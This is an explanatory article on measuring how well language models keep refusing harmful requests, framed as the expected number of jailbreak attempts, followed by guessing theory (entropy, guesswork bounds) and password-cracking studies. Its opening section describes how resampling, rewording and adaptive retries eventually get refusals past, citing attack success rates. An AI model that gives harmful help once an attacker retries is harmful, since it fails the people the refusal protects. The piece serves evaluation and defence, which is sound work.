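# Measuring refusal robustness by the expected number of attempts an attacker needs

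## Why one refusal says little about a persistent attacker

Refusal robustness is how well a language model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone is trying to make it comply. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, for example, and many add filters that screen the user's message, the model's answer, or both. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give harmful help it should refuse.

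Evaluators usually measure refusal robustness by giving a model each request from a list of harmful ones and reporting the share it refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five component tests checks whether the refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers harmful requests made in a single message.

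When testers send each request only once, the refusal rate describes what happens to someone who asks once and gives up if refused. An attacker can use a script to send thousands of attempts, and may want only one harmful answer. For that attacker, the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer is a more useful measure.

### The system under test

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a pipeline. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, perhaps by rewording it, and the target model responds. A judge, either a person or a program, marks the response 1 if it counts as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. One pass through the pipeline is one attempt.

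An attacker's target includes the filters as well as the model. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic releases Fable to everyone with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. In those areas, an attempt count for one is a poor guide to the other.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition alone can do. The researchers gave 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model from Meta. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. They then asked for 100 responses to each request, without changing the wording. A judge program that scored how specific and convincing the answers were now found a success on half the requests. The researchers' own informal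 reading put the figure at about 42%.

The other judges gave higher figures. One only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, and it counted a success on all 50 requests, although some of the answers were incoherent. So the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge, but even under the strictest one, the model went from refusing every request to failing on roughly two in five.

### Why the answer changes between attempts

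A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws. Each token affects the ones after it, so a different draw in the first few words can turn a refusal into an answer.

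Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. He gave 876 plain harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. At temperature 1.0, changing only the seed changed the label on about 13 to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the label still changed on 5 to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes these changes to noise in the judge's labels and, probably, to small differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic.

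Not all of this variation is dangerous. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, the model's decisions varied by far the most on copyright requests and hardly at all on the few self-harm requests. A single sample from this model agreed with the verdict from all samples combined 92.5% of the time. That is decent agreement for judging what the model usually does, but it is the wrong standard for an attacker who can retry. A request that the model refuses 19 times in 20 counts as "refused" by majority, yet an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get the model to comply.

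The attacker can also add variation by randomly rewording the request or by having a second language model rewrite it after each refusal. Without some source of variation, repeated attempts produce the same response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this fault in one arm of their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, which sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Every response was genuine, but all 100 were identical, so they amounted to a single attempt. They reran the experiment at temperature 1.0 and recommend routinely counting the distinct responses to each request.

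The judge can vary as well. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used language models as judges and compared counting a success after one verdict that the response was harmful with counting it only after ten such verdicts out of ten. The stricter rule lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across their 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The gap disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. Some of the successes counted over many attempts are therefore judging errors, and a longer test creates more opportunities for them.

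### From one attempt to many

The single-sample refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses when a tester asks each one once. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every non-refusal counts as harmful help, ASR@1 is 100% minus the single-sample refusal rate. Attempts to first success is the number of attempts up to and including the first that succeeds. N_τ is the smallest N at which ASR@N reaches a chosen share τ, such as 50% or 95%.

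The simplest case connects all of these. Take one request and one fixed attack, and suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

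The average count follows from asking how likely the attacker is to need each attempt. The attacker always makes the first one. A second is necessary with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of attempts to first success:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the first formula with p = 0.01. The attacker has a 1% chance of success with one attempt and about a 60% chance with 90. Extending their calculation to 400 attempts gives about a 98% chance, although the model hasn't changed and each attempt still has only a 1% chance of success.

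Attackers here need 100 attempts on average, but the number varies widely. Half would succeed by attempt 69, and one in twenty would still be trying after nearly 300.

The table applies the formulas to four refusal rates, assuming every request has the same p. The figures are calculated, not measured on any model.

| Single-sample refusal rate | p | Average attempts to first success | Attempts to reach 50% | ASR@90 | ASR@400 |
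| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 60% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 8.6% | 33% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 0.9% | 3.9% |

Refusal rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a chart from 0 to 100%, but an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to succeed against the first model and 1,000 against the second. A small test may not distinguish the two models. With 100 requests and one attempt at each, the 99% model has a 37% chance of refusing every request.

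This makes the lack of single-attempt successes in the Llama 2 result less surprising. If all 50 requests had the same per-attempt success probability p, success on half of them within 100 attempts would put p at about 0.7%. A tester who asked each request once would then see no successes about 71% of the time.

Real systems follow the formula only loosely. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it. On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but 12 of 100 requests got through within 100 attempts. With p = 0.002, the formula predicts 18, which is the right order of magnitude.

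Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, works much worse for the figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures are for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model is no longer recent. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A constant p of 4.7% predicts 38% at ten attempts, which is close, but 99% at 100, which is far too high. This is probably because some cases are much harder than others, so the cases that remain after the first few attempts are mostly hard ones. The shortcut 1/p gives an average of about 21 attempts, but in 37% of cases the attacker still hadn't succeeded after 100.

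The attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may raise p over successive attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe such adaptive attacks. A provider can reduce the attacker's overall chance of success by suspending suspicious accounts before an attempt succeeds.

### Guessing and the work factor

In computer security, the effort it takes to break a system is called the work factor. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as the effort or time that a potential intruder with a specified level of expertise and resources would expect to spend getting into a system or defeating a protective measure. The work factor therefore depends on both the system and the attacker.

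Password guessing shows why one refusal reveals little about whether a persistent attacker will succeed. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords of four lower-case letters. If the owner picks one at random, a guesser who works through the list needs about 228,000 guesses on average. Someone who types one guess every five seconds would need about 13 days without a break, while a program that tests a million guesses per second gets through the entire list in under half a second. The same number of guesses is a serious obstacle for the person typing but not for the program.

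Repeated jailbreak attempts are like password guesses in that each takes some effort, most fail, and one success is enough. However, a password guesser can rule out each wrong guess, so the search must end, while an attacker who resamples the same model can't narrow the search this way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who has failed 99 times still needs another 100 attempts on average. The designer of a password system can also calculate the number of possible passwords in advance, although the real difficulty depends on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, because people favor certain passwords. Testers have to measure p because they can't calculate it from a model's design.

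Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to jailbreak testing. They imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies at once; the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%, despite the tenfold difference in effort. Raising N therefore does not by itself fix the problem with single-sample rates, which make strong models look alike, because a large N makes weak models look alike. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is not a sensible goal.

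Published results rarely let readers judge how well a model resists a persistent attacker. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

Even a developer who wanted to publish an attempt count as a measure of a model's resistance would have to choose a statistic, a set of requests and a type of attacker. The average number of attempts can be far from the median, and both can be far from the number needed to get the model to comply with 95% of requests. A list made up mostly of copyright requests would give a different count from a list about weapons. An attacker who wants one harmful answer can stop at the first success, but one who wants a prompt to reuse or pass on needs it to work repeatedly, which is closer to the standard that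 Monteuuis and colleagues apply.

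## How many guesses a secret takes

The guessing problem has an exact form in information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information. Someone picks a secret from a list in which some entries are more likely than others. A guesser knows the list and the probabilities, but can only ask "Is it this one?" until the answer is yes. Massey (1994) set out the problem in a one-page paper, *Guessing and Entropy*, using the example of a codebreaker who tries secret keys one at a time.

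Number the possible values from most to least likely, so that p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ p_3 and so on, and guess them in that order. The first value takes one guess, the second takes two, and value i takes i. This count is the guesswork, G, and its average weights each count by its probability:

E[G] = 1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + 3·p_3 + … = Σ i·p_i

With n equally likely values, the average comes to (n + 1)/2, just over half the list.

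When some values of a secret are likelier than others, the average number of guesses can be far from the number most guessers need. Suppose a secret takes one favorite value half the time and otherwise takes one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 other values, all equally likely. Each of those other values has probability 2^−21, or about one in two million. A guesser who tries the favorite first succeeds immediately half the time. Otherwise, the guesser has to work through the other values and needs about 524,290 guesses on average. The average over both cases is about 262,145 guesses, although the median is 1. Fewer than one guesser in five needs a number of guesses within a factor of two of that average.

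### The best order

Guessing values from most to least likely gives the lowest average number of guesses. If a guesser tries a value with probability 0.1 third and a value with probability 0.3 eighth, swapping them saves five guesses in 30% of cases and adds five in 10%, so the average falls by one guess. In general, if guess j comes after guess i and is more likely to be right, swapping them lowers the average by (j − i)(p_j − p_i). Any list that isn't in decreasing order of probability contains such a pair, so only a list in that order can't be improved by a swap.

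The same order is also best for a guesser who has to stop early, because its first N guesses are at least as likely to include the secret as any other N guesses. So a guesser doesn't have to choose between a low average number of guesses and a good chance of quick success.

For the secret with one favorite value, guessing in random order would take 524,289 guesses on average, twice as many as the best order. Leaving the favorite until last would take about 786,000.

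### Measuring unpredictability

Calculating average guesswork directly requires the whole sorted list of probabilities, which is often infeasible to produce. *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 128-bit encryption key, for which an evaluator would have to sort 2^128 probabilities. Entropy is much easier to calculate. If a secret consists of independent parts, such as the 16 bytes of that key, the evaluator can calculate the entropy of each part and add the results.

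Shannon entropy is the best known:

H = Σ p_i·log₂(1/p_i)

The term log₂(1/p_i) is the surprise, in bits, of seeing value i. A value with probability one half has 1 bit of surprise, and a value with probability one eighth has 3 bits. Shannon entropy is the average surprise. In the example, the surprise is 1 bit half the time and 21 bits the other half, so H = 11 bits.

Those 11 bits correspond to a number of questions, but the questions are more powerful than guesses. In *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy*, Malone and Sullivan describe a game in which the guesser can ask whether the secret is in a given set of values. A good player needs about H questions on average. In the example, the player first asks whether the secret is the favorite. If it isn't, 20 more questions are enough to search the other million values, since each can rule out half of those left. The player therefore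 asks one question half the time and 21 the other half, or 11 on average. A guesser at a login screen can test only one value at a time.

Min-entropy depends only on the best single guess:

H_∞ = log₂(1/p_1)

The min-entropy here is 1 bit because the first guess succeeds with probability one half. It would be 1 bit whether the other half of the probability belonged to one value or was spread over a trillion.

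Both belong to a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = log₂(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

for any positive α other than 1. A low order gives unlikely values more influence, and a high order gives likely values more. As α approaches 1 the formula approaches Shannon entropy, and as α grows without limit it approaches min-entropy. When all values are equally likely, every order gives the same figure, which is log₂ of the number of values. Otherwise the entropy falls as the order rises. In the example, it goes from nearly 20 bits at orders close to 0, down through 11 bits at order 1, towards 1 bit at very high orders.

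For guessing, the important order is 1/2:

H_1/2 = 2·log₂(Σ √p_i)

The favorite contributes √(1/2), or about 0.7, to the sum. The others contribute 2^−10.5 each, or about 724 in total. The square of the sum is about 525,300, so H_1/2 is just over 19 bits.

### Shannon entropy as a lower bound

Cryptographers long used 2^H as a rule of thumb for the number of guesses. For n equally likely values, 2^H equals n, and the average number of guesses is (2^H + 1)/2. Malone and Sullivan tested this formula on a million random distributions over 2 to 20 values. The true average was always between about 0.7 and 1 times the formula's result, so on that evidence the rule looks quite safe.

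Half of it is. Massey proved that whenever H is at least 2 bits,

E[G] ≥ 2^H/4 + 1

His proof turns the question round: among all distributions with average guesswork A, which has the most entropy? The answer is the geometric distribution, where each value is less likely than the one before it by a constant factor. (Attempts to first success follow the same pattern when every attempt has the same chance of succeeding.) Its entropy is

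log₂(A − 1) + A·log₂(A/(A − 1))

The second term equals 2 when A = 2, where the entropy is also 2 bits, and it shrinks towards 1.44 as A grows. So a distribution with at least 2 bits of entropy can have at most log₂(A − 1) + 2 bits. Solving for A gives the bound.

The 2-bit condition is necessary because a secret known with certainty has zero entropy, and the formula would give a minimum of 1.25 guesses when one is enough. Tănăsescu and colleagues discuss an alternative bound from Olivier Rioul, 2^H/e + 1/2, which holds for every H. They show that no bound of this form can be tighter when the entropy is large.

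For the secret with one especially likely value, Massey's lower bound on the average number of guesses is 513, and Rioul's is about 754. Both bounds are correct, but the true average is 262,145.

Massey also showed that there is no corresponding upper bound. A secret can have one almost certain value, with the small remaining probability spread over an enormous number of others. Adding more of these other values raises the average guesswork roughly in proportion to their number, but raises the entropy only with the logarithm of that number. Massey's construction has L values, and the most likely one has probability 1 − 2(A − 1)/L. The average guesswork is exactly A for any L, while the entropy shrinks towards zero as L grows. With A = 1,000 and L = one billion, the first guess fails only about twice in a million tries and the entropy is about 0.0001 bits, yet the average is 1,000 guesses.

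The running example has the same weakness. If the most likely secret had 2^40 alternatives instead of 2^20, Shannon entropy would rise from 11 to 21 bits. The rule-of-thumb estimate would rise from about 1,000 guesses to about a million, while the true average would rise from 262,145 to about 275 billion.

A guesser who also knows M, the number of possible values, can get an upper bound. In a 1998 discussion on a cryptography newsgroup, *Entropy vs Work (Mistake in Crypto FAQ?)*, David Wagner quoted a result by Robert McEliece and Zhong Yu that rearranges to

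E[G] ≤ 1 + H·(M − 1)/(2·log₂ M)

In the example this gives about 288,000, which is only 10% too high. But the bound grows almost in proportion to M, so it isn't very useful for secrets like human-chosen passwords, where the list of possible values has no clear end.

### Where the square root comes from

Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, found the entropy that does follow the average:

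(Σ √p_i)²/(1 + ln M) ≤ E[G] ≤ (Σ √p_i)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and (Σ √p_i)² is 2 to the power H_1/2. For the running example, the limits are about 35,300 and 525,300. *Comments on "An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding"* (Boztas, 1997) later halved the upper limit, which brings it to about 262,700, within 0.2% of the true average.

A simple case shows why the formula uses square roots. Suppose K equally likely values have a combined probability of w. With probability w the secret is among them, and the guesser then needs about K/2 guesses to find it, so the group adds about wK/2 to the average number of guesses. Each value has probability w/K. Adding up the K square roots gives K·√(w/K) = √(wK), and squaring gives wK, which is twice the group's contribution. Adding up the probabilities themselves would give only w, which doesn't depend on the number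 of values. For the million unlikely values, w is 1/2 and K is 2^20, so wK/2 is 2^18 = 262,144.

Both limits have short proofs. For the upper one, multiply out (Σ √p_i)². The result contains every p_i once, and these add up to 1. It also contains 2√(p_i·p_j) for every pair of values. In a sorted list, the later value j of each pair is no likelier than the earlier one, so √(p_i·p_j) is at least p_j. Value j comes after j − 1 others, which gives

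(Σ √p_i)² ≥ 1 + 2·Σ (j − 1)·p_j = 2·E[G] − 1

Average guesswork is therefore at most half of (Σ √p_i)², plus one half.

The lower limit uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Write √p_i as √(i·p_i) times √(1/i). Then

(Σ √p_i)² ≤ (Σ i·p_i)·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The first factor on the right is E[G], and the second is at most 1 + ln M.

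Where the true average falls between the limits depends on the distribution. The running example is close to the halved upper limit. If the probability of value i is instead proportional to 1/i², again with about a million values, the average is 8.8 guesses, close to the lower limit of 8.5 and far below Arikan's upper limit of 127. (The quantity (Σ √p_i)² is also the exact average for a guesser who draws values at random in the best possible proportions and keeps no record of failures, as *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) shows.)

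Arikan's theorem also covers other measures of effort. If G guesses take G^ρ units of effort, the relevant entropy has order 1/(1 + ρ). A quantum computer can search a list in a number of steps that grows with the square root of G, so ρ is 1/2 and *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses order 2/3 for quantum attackers.

Andersson (2014), in *Exact Probability Distribution versus Entropy*, compared the lower bounds with the average number of guesses for words made from ten letters with randomly chosen probabilities. She calculated the average exactly for words of up to five letters and used close numerical estimates for longer ones. The rule of thumb, (2^H + 1)/2, was too high for words shorter than 11 letters and too low for long ones. At 20 letters, Massey's and Arikan's lower bounds were both too low by about a factor of ten, and Massey's was closer. Arikan's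 bound is better for sufficiently long words, because the factor 1 + ln M grows only in proportion to the length of the word while the average grows exponentially.

The table sets out what each figure for the running example measures.

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | The chance that the first guess is right (one half) |
| Shannon entropy | 11 bits | Average number of yes-or-no questions if each can cover a whole set of values |
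| Order-1/2 Rényi entropy | About 19 bits | The approximate size of the average guesswork, as a power of 2 |
| Median guesswork | 1 guess | Guesses needed for an even chance of success |
| Average guesswork | About 262,145 guesses | Guesses per secret for someone who must find every one |

An attacker needs about 262 million guesses to open all of a thousand locks with secrets like this, but can open about 500 of them by guessing once at each.

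### When entropy and guesswork disagree

John Pliam, who according to Andersson introduced the word "guesswork", started the newsgroup discussion by objecting to a claim in the newsgroup's FAQ that a codebreaker will typically find a key within 2^H guesses. He called this dangerously wrong as a general rule. *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (Pliam, 1998) makes the full case against treating entropy as a measure of work.

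His counterexample uses a number a that is a power of 2. The first k values have probabilities 1/a, 1/a², 1/a³ and so on down to 1/a^k. Enough further values, each with probability 1/a^k, bring the total to 1. As k grows, the chance of success within 2^H guesses approaches 1/(a − 1), even when the guesser uses the best order. With a = 1,024, that is about one in a thousand.

Rick Heylen, another participant, replied that such distributions are mathematical curiosities, too large and too uneven to occur in cryptography. Pliam answered that cryptography is full of very large sets. He added that passwords become less likely in a similar pattern, from dictionary words, to words with a number attached, to random strings, but acknowledged that only data could confirm the rate.

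Heylen has a point about the extreme cases, since lowering the guesser's chance of success to one in a thousand takes an astronomically long list of possible values. But the rule can fail less severely with a much shorter list. With a = 4 and k = 10, there are about 700,000 possible values and 14.2 bits of entropy. Under the rule, the guesser should succeed within about 19,000 guesses, but does so only 35% of the time.

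Heylen also gave an example of the opposite error, where entropy makes a secret look safer than it is. A faulty generator of 128-bit keys returns one particular key once in 120 times and is otherwise random. Its Shannon entropy is still just over 127 bits, but anyone who knows the fault can unlock 0.8% of messages with one guess each.

Entropy can even rank two secrets in the wrong order. A secret drawn evenly from 4,096 values has more Shannon entropy than the running example, 12 bits against 11, but its average guesswork is only about 2,049 against 262,145. Which secret is safer depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. Up to about 2,050 guesses, the attacker has a better chance against the secret with the favorite value. After 4,096 guesses, the attacker is certain to have found the evenly drawn secret but will have missed the other nearly half the time.

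*Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (Rezaee, Beirami and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for long strings of independent characters. It compares strings with equal total Shannon entropy, so strings with more predictable characters must be longer. A uniformly random string takes the fewest guesses on average, which makes it the weakest by that measure, but it is the hardest to find for an attacker who can make only enough guesses for a small chance of success.

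Two of the sources in the experiments have about 9 bits of entropy each. One is nine fair coin flips, and the other is 18 flips of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time. The figures below come from an exact calculation for both.

| | 9 fair flips | 18 biased flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success on the first guess | 0.2% | 12% |
| Chance of success within 19 guesses | 3.7% | 40% |
| Median guesswork | 256 | 75 |
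| Average guesswork | 257 | 904 |

The two strings have the same Shannon entropy, but the biased one takes more than three times as many guesses on average and less than a third as many at the median.

Shannon entropy alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of guesses needed for a chosen chance of success, the kind of partial guessing measure that password researchers use. Pliam showed this in 2000, as Glaser (2025) recounts in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen*.

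### Long secrets

Shannon entropy is relevant to guessing when the secret is a long string of independent characters. Nearly all the probability for such a string lies in a "typical" set of about 2^(nH) strings, where n is the length and H is the entropy per character, and these strings have roughly equal probabilities. Malone and Sullivan suggest that the faulty rule of thumb came from applying this fact to single, short secrets.

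*Tail Exponents of Conditional Guesswork via the Method of Types* (Girish, Motter and Telatar, 2026) gives a short proof that, for a long string of n characters, a guesser with 2^(nh) guesses almost always fails if h is below the Shannon entropy per character and almost always succeeds if h is above it. The average number of guesses needed still grows at the faster rate set by the order-1/2 entropy.

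If each character in a string of zeros and ones has probability 0.11 of being a one, the Shannon entropy is 0.50 bits per character and the order-1/2 entropy is 0.70. At 100 characters, the average guesswork is about a million times the median. A typical string has 11 ones, but the strings that contribute most to the average have around 26. Strings with 26 or more ones occur only about twice in 100,000 draws, but they come so late in the guessing order that they contribute more to the average than all the ordinary strings.

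*Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (Christiansen and Duffy, 2012) describes the full distribution of guesswork with a large-deviation principle, a rule for how quickly unusual outcomes become rarer as the string gets longer. In base 2, the probability that guesswork for a string of n characters is close to 2^(nx) shrinks roughly as 2^(−n·Λ(x)), where Λ(x) is zero when x equals the Shannon entropy per character and positive everywhere else.

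This explains the gap between the typical count and the average. A count of 2^(nx) contributes its size times its probability, roughly 2^(n(x − Λ(x))), to the average, so the largest value of x − Λ(x) sets the average's growth rate. For the string with 11% ones, x − Λ(x) is largest at x = 0.83, where Λ(x) is 0.13, so the growth rate is 0.70, which is the order-1/2 entropy.

Christiansen and Duffy also proved that the average of the logarithm of guesswork, divided by the length of the string, tends to the Shannon entropy per character as the string grows. Taking logarithms first keeps a few enormous counts from dominating the average. Even in the running example, where the string is not long, the average of log₂ G is about 9.3, fairly close to the 11 bits of Shannon entropy, while log₂ of the average is 18.

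Their result can also be used to estimate the probability of the n-th most likely string without finding that string. For 15-character strings made from three symbols, the estimate closely matched the exact probabilities of all 14 million strings. The estimate takes no more work for 100-character strings, of which there are about 5 × 10^47.

All these growth rates assume an attacker whose number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the secret. If a login screen locks after a handful of wrong guesses, min-entropy is the figure to use. Girish and colleagues consider an attacker who has seen about half the characters of a password. The characters are drawn independently from 100 symbols, some more common than others. After the leak, each character contributes about 0.83 bits of min-entropy on average. Keeping the attacker's chance of success to one in a million requires about 20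 bits, so the password needs about 24 characters.

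## What password-cracking studies found

The theory of guessing assumes that the guesser knows how likely each secret is. Until attackers began to publish large lists of passwords stolen from websites, researchers had little data on these probabilities and often estimated a password's strength with a formula for its entropy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most influential formula for password strength in 2006. It scores the passwords that a website's rules would produce. The first character counts for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, each of the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5, and each later one for 1. Requiring both capitals and non-letters adds 6 bits, and rejecting dictionary words adds up to 6 more. NIST treated the total, H, as the length of a random key, so it estimated an attacker's chance of success as the number of guesses divided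 by 2^H.

In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the formula on 32 million passwords stolen from RockYou, a maker of applications for social networks. They sorted five million of these by popularity and used them as a list of guesses against a separate set of one million. To imitate a minimum-length rule, they kept only the test passwords that met it.

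NIST's lower security level allows an attacker at most a 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%) chance of success. The table shows how many guesses the formula allows at that level and what share of the passwords those guesses actually cracked.

| Minimum length | Entropy under NIST's formula | Guesses allowed | Share cracked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 3.2% |
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 256 | 6.0% |
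| 9 characters | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.2% |
| 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.1% |

The attacker did 33 to 74 times better than the formula predicts. With many more guesses, the formula instead overestimates the attacker's success. For passwords of at least seven characters, it predicts that 50,000 guesses will crack 76%, but they cracked only a little over 25%.

Changing the number of bits per character can't fix both errors, because the formula gives every guess the same chance of being right. In practice, the first four guesses cracked nearly 1% of these passwords, and later guesses each cracked far fewer. Banning popular passwords doesn't make the formula accurate either. When Weir and colleagues removed the 50,000 most popular passwords and told the attacker which ones they were, 4,096 guesses cracked 0.85% of the rest, nearly nine times the predicted share.

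### The shape of real password lists

In *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices*, Malone and Maher compared two simple models with four leaked password lists, the smallest from 1,795 users of an Irish website and the largest from RockYou. The uniform model makes every password on a list equally likely. The Zipf model gives the r-th most common password a probability proportional to 1/r^s. They fitted the exponent s to each list.

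A statistical test rejected an exact Zipf distribution for three of the four lists, but the Zipf model's estimates of guesswork and entropy were still usable, within a factor of two of the figures from the data. The Zipf model tended to underestimate guesswork, while the uniform model overestimated it. With Malone and Maher's fitted values, the uniform model gives RockYou an average of 7.2 million guesses and the Zipf model gives 2.6 million. The average for the actual list lies between them. On the two smallest lists, where over 90% of passwords were distinct, the uniform model was closer.

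The uniform model is least accurate for min-entropy. It gives 23.8 bits for RockYou, but the true figure is 6.8 bits because 0.9% of users had the password "123456". The Zipf model gives about 7.2 bits. The uniform model also tends to overestimate Shannon entropy, while the Zipf model is reasonably close. Both models are close to the data for order-1/2 Rényi entropy, because this measure gives heavy weight to the many rare passwords.

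A real attacker doesn't know the exact probability of each password on the target site, but Malone and Maher found that another site's list is a good substitute. The million most popular RockYou passwords included those of close to 40% of users on the other lists.

### Why the plain average fails

Malone and Maher's averages are in the millions only because the two researchers treat each list as complete. Under that assumption, even the most unusual RockYou password takes at most 14.3 million guesses, the number of distinct passwords on the list. An attacker who didn't have the list could need more guesses than that.

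Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, shows how much this matters. More than twenty RockYou users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings, and finding one of those takes about 2^127 guesses on average. These users make up more than one in 2^21 of the total, so they alone raise the average over all users to at least 2^106, or about 8 × 10^31 guesses. No sensible attacker would pursue those accounts, and their strength does nothing to protect anyone else's. (A few requests that a language model almost never answers can distort an average number of jailbreak attempts in the same way.)

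Collecting more passwords wouldn't solve the problem, because a researcher would need a sample far larger than 2^128 to confirm that the strings are random.

### Partial guessing measures

Bonneau instead uses measures that describe an attacker who gives up on the hardest accounts. As before, p_1 is the probability of the most popular password, p_2 that of the next, and so on.

The β-success-rate, which Boztas defined, is the share of accounts that an attacker breaks with β guesses at each:

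λ_β = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_β

The α-work-factor, from Pliam, is the number of guesses per account that an attacker must be ready to make to break a share α of accounts:

μ_α = the smallest j for which p_1 + p_2 + … + p_j ≥ α

These have the same form as two measures for language models. The β-success-rate corresponds to ASR@N, and the α-work-factor to N_τ.

The α-work-factor is a limit per account, and an attacker stops early on any account that opens sooner. Bonneau introduced α-guesswork to count the guesses that the attacker actually makes, on average:

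G_α = (1 − λ)·μ_α + Σ i·p_i, with the sum running from i = 1 to μ_α

λ is the share of accounts the attacker breaks with up to μ_α guesses per account, which is α or slightly more. The first term covers the accounts the attacker fails to break, each of which takes all μ_α guesses. The sum covers the accounts the attacker breaks. At α = 1 the attacker breaks every account, and the formula gives ordinary guesswork.

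In the earlier example of a secret with one favorite value and about a million others, one guess at each account breaks half of the accounts. To break three quarters, an attacker must make up to 524,289 guesses at each account, with an average of about 196,600.

Bonneau converts all three measures to bits by finding the length of a random key that would resist the same attack equally well. If a key has N equally likely values, β guesses find it with probability β/N. Setting this equal to λ_β gives N = β/λ_β, so the equivalent key length is log₂(β/λ_β). The same method converts the α-work-factor to log₂(μ_α/λ).

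For α-guesswork, the attacker makes G_α/λ guesses for each account broken, while a random key takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average. Equating the two gives the first term below. The second term is a correction that makes the result the same at every α when all values are equally likely:

log₂(2·G_α/λ − 1) + log₂(1/(2 − λ))

In the example, an attacker who wants half the accounts faces the equivalent of a 1-bit key. An attacker who wants three quarters faces about 19 bits, measured by either the work factor or guesswork. For targets up to half the accounts, these two measures never differ by more than 1 bit.

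### Seventy million Yahoo passwords

All these measures depend only on how often each password occurs, so Bonneau could study passwords without seeing them. Yahoo let him place a program in front of some of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. The program added the same secret random value to every password and applied a hash function, which turns a given input into the same scrambled code each time. It counted how often each code occurred and kept a separate list of scrambled usernames to avoid counting anyone twice. The experimenters destroyed the secret value before the analysis, so nobody could test guesses against the codes.

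The program recorded 69,301,337 users. Bonneau (2015), in *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus*, later released the counts with changes to protect users' privacy.

The table gives the results for an attacker who tries passwords in the best order. The guess counts for 25%, 50% and 75% are Bonneau's work factors converted from bits.

| Guesses per account | Share of accounts broken | Equivalent random key |
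| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | 1.8% | 9.1 bits |
| About 55,000 | 25% | 17.7 bits |
| About 2.1 million | 50% | 22.0 bits |
| About 106 million | 75% | 27.1 bits |

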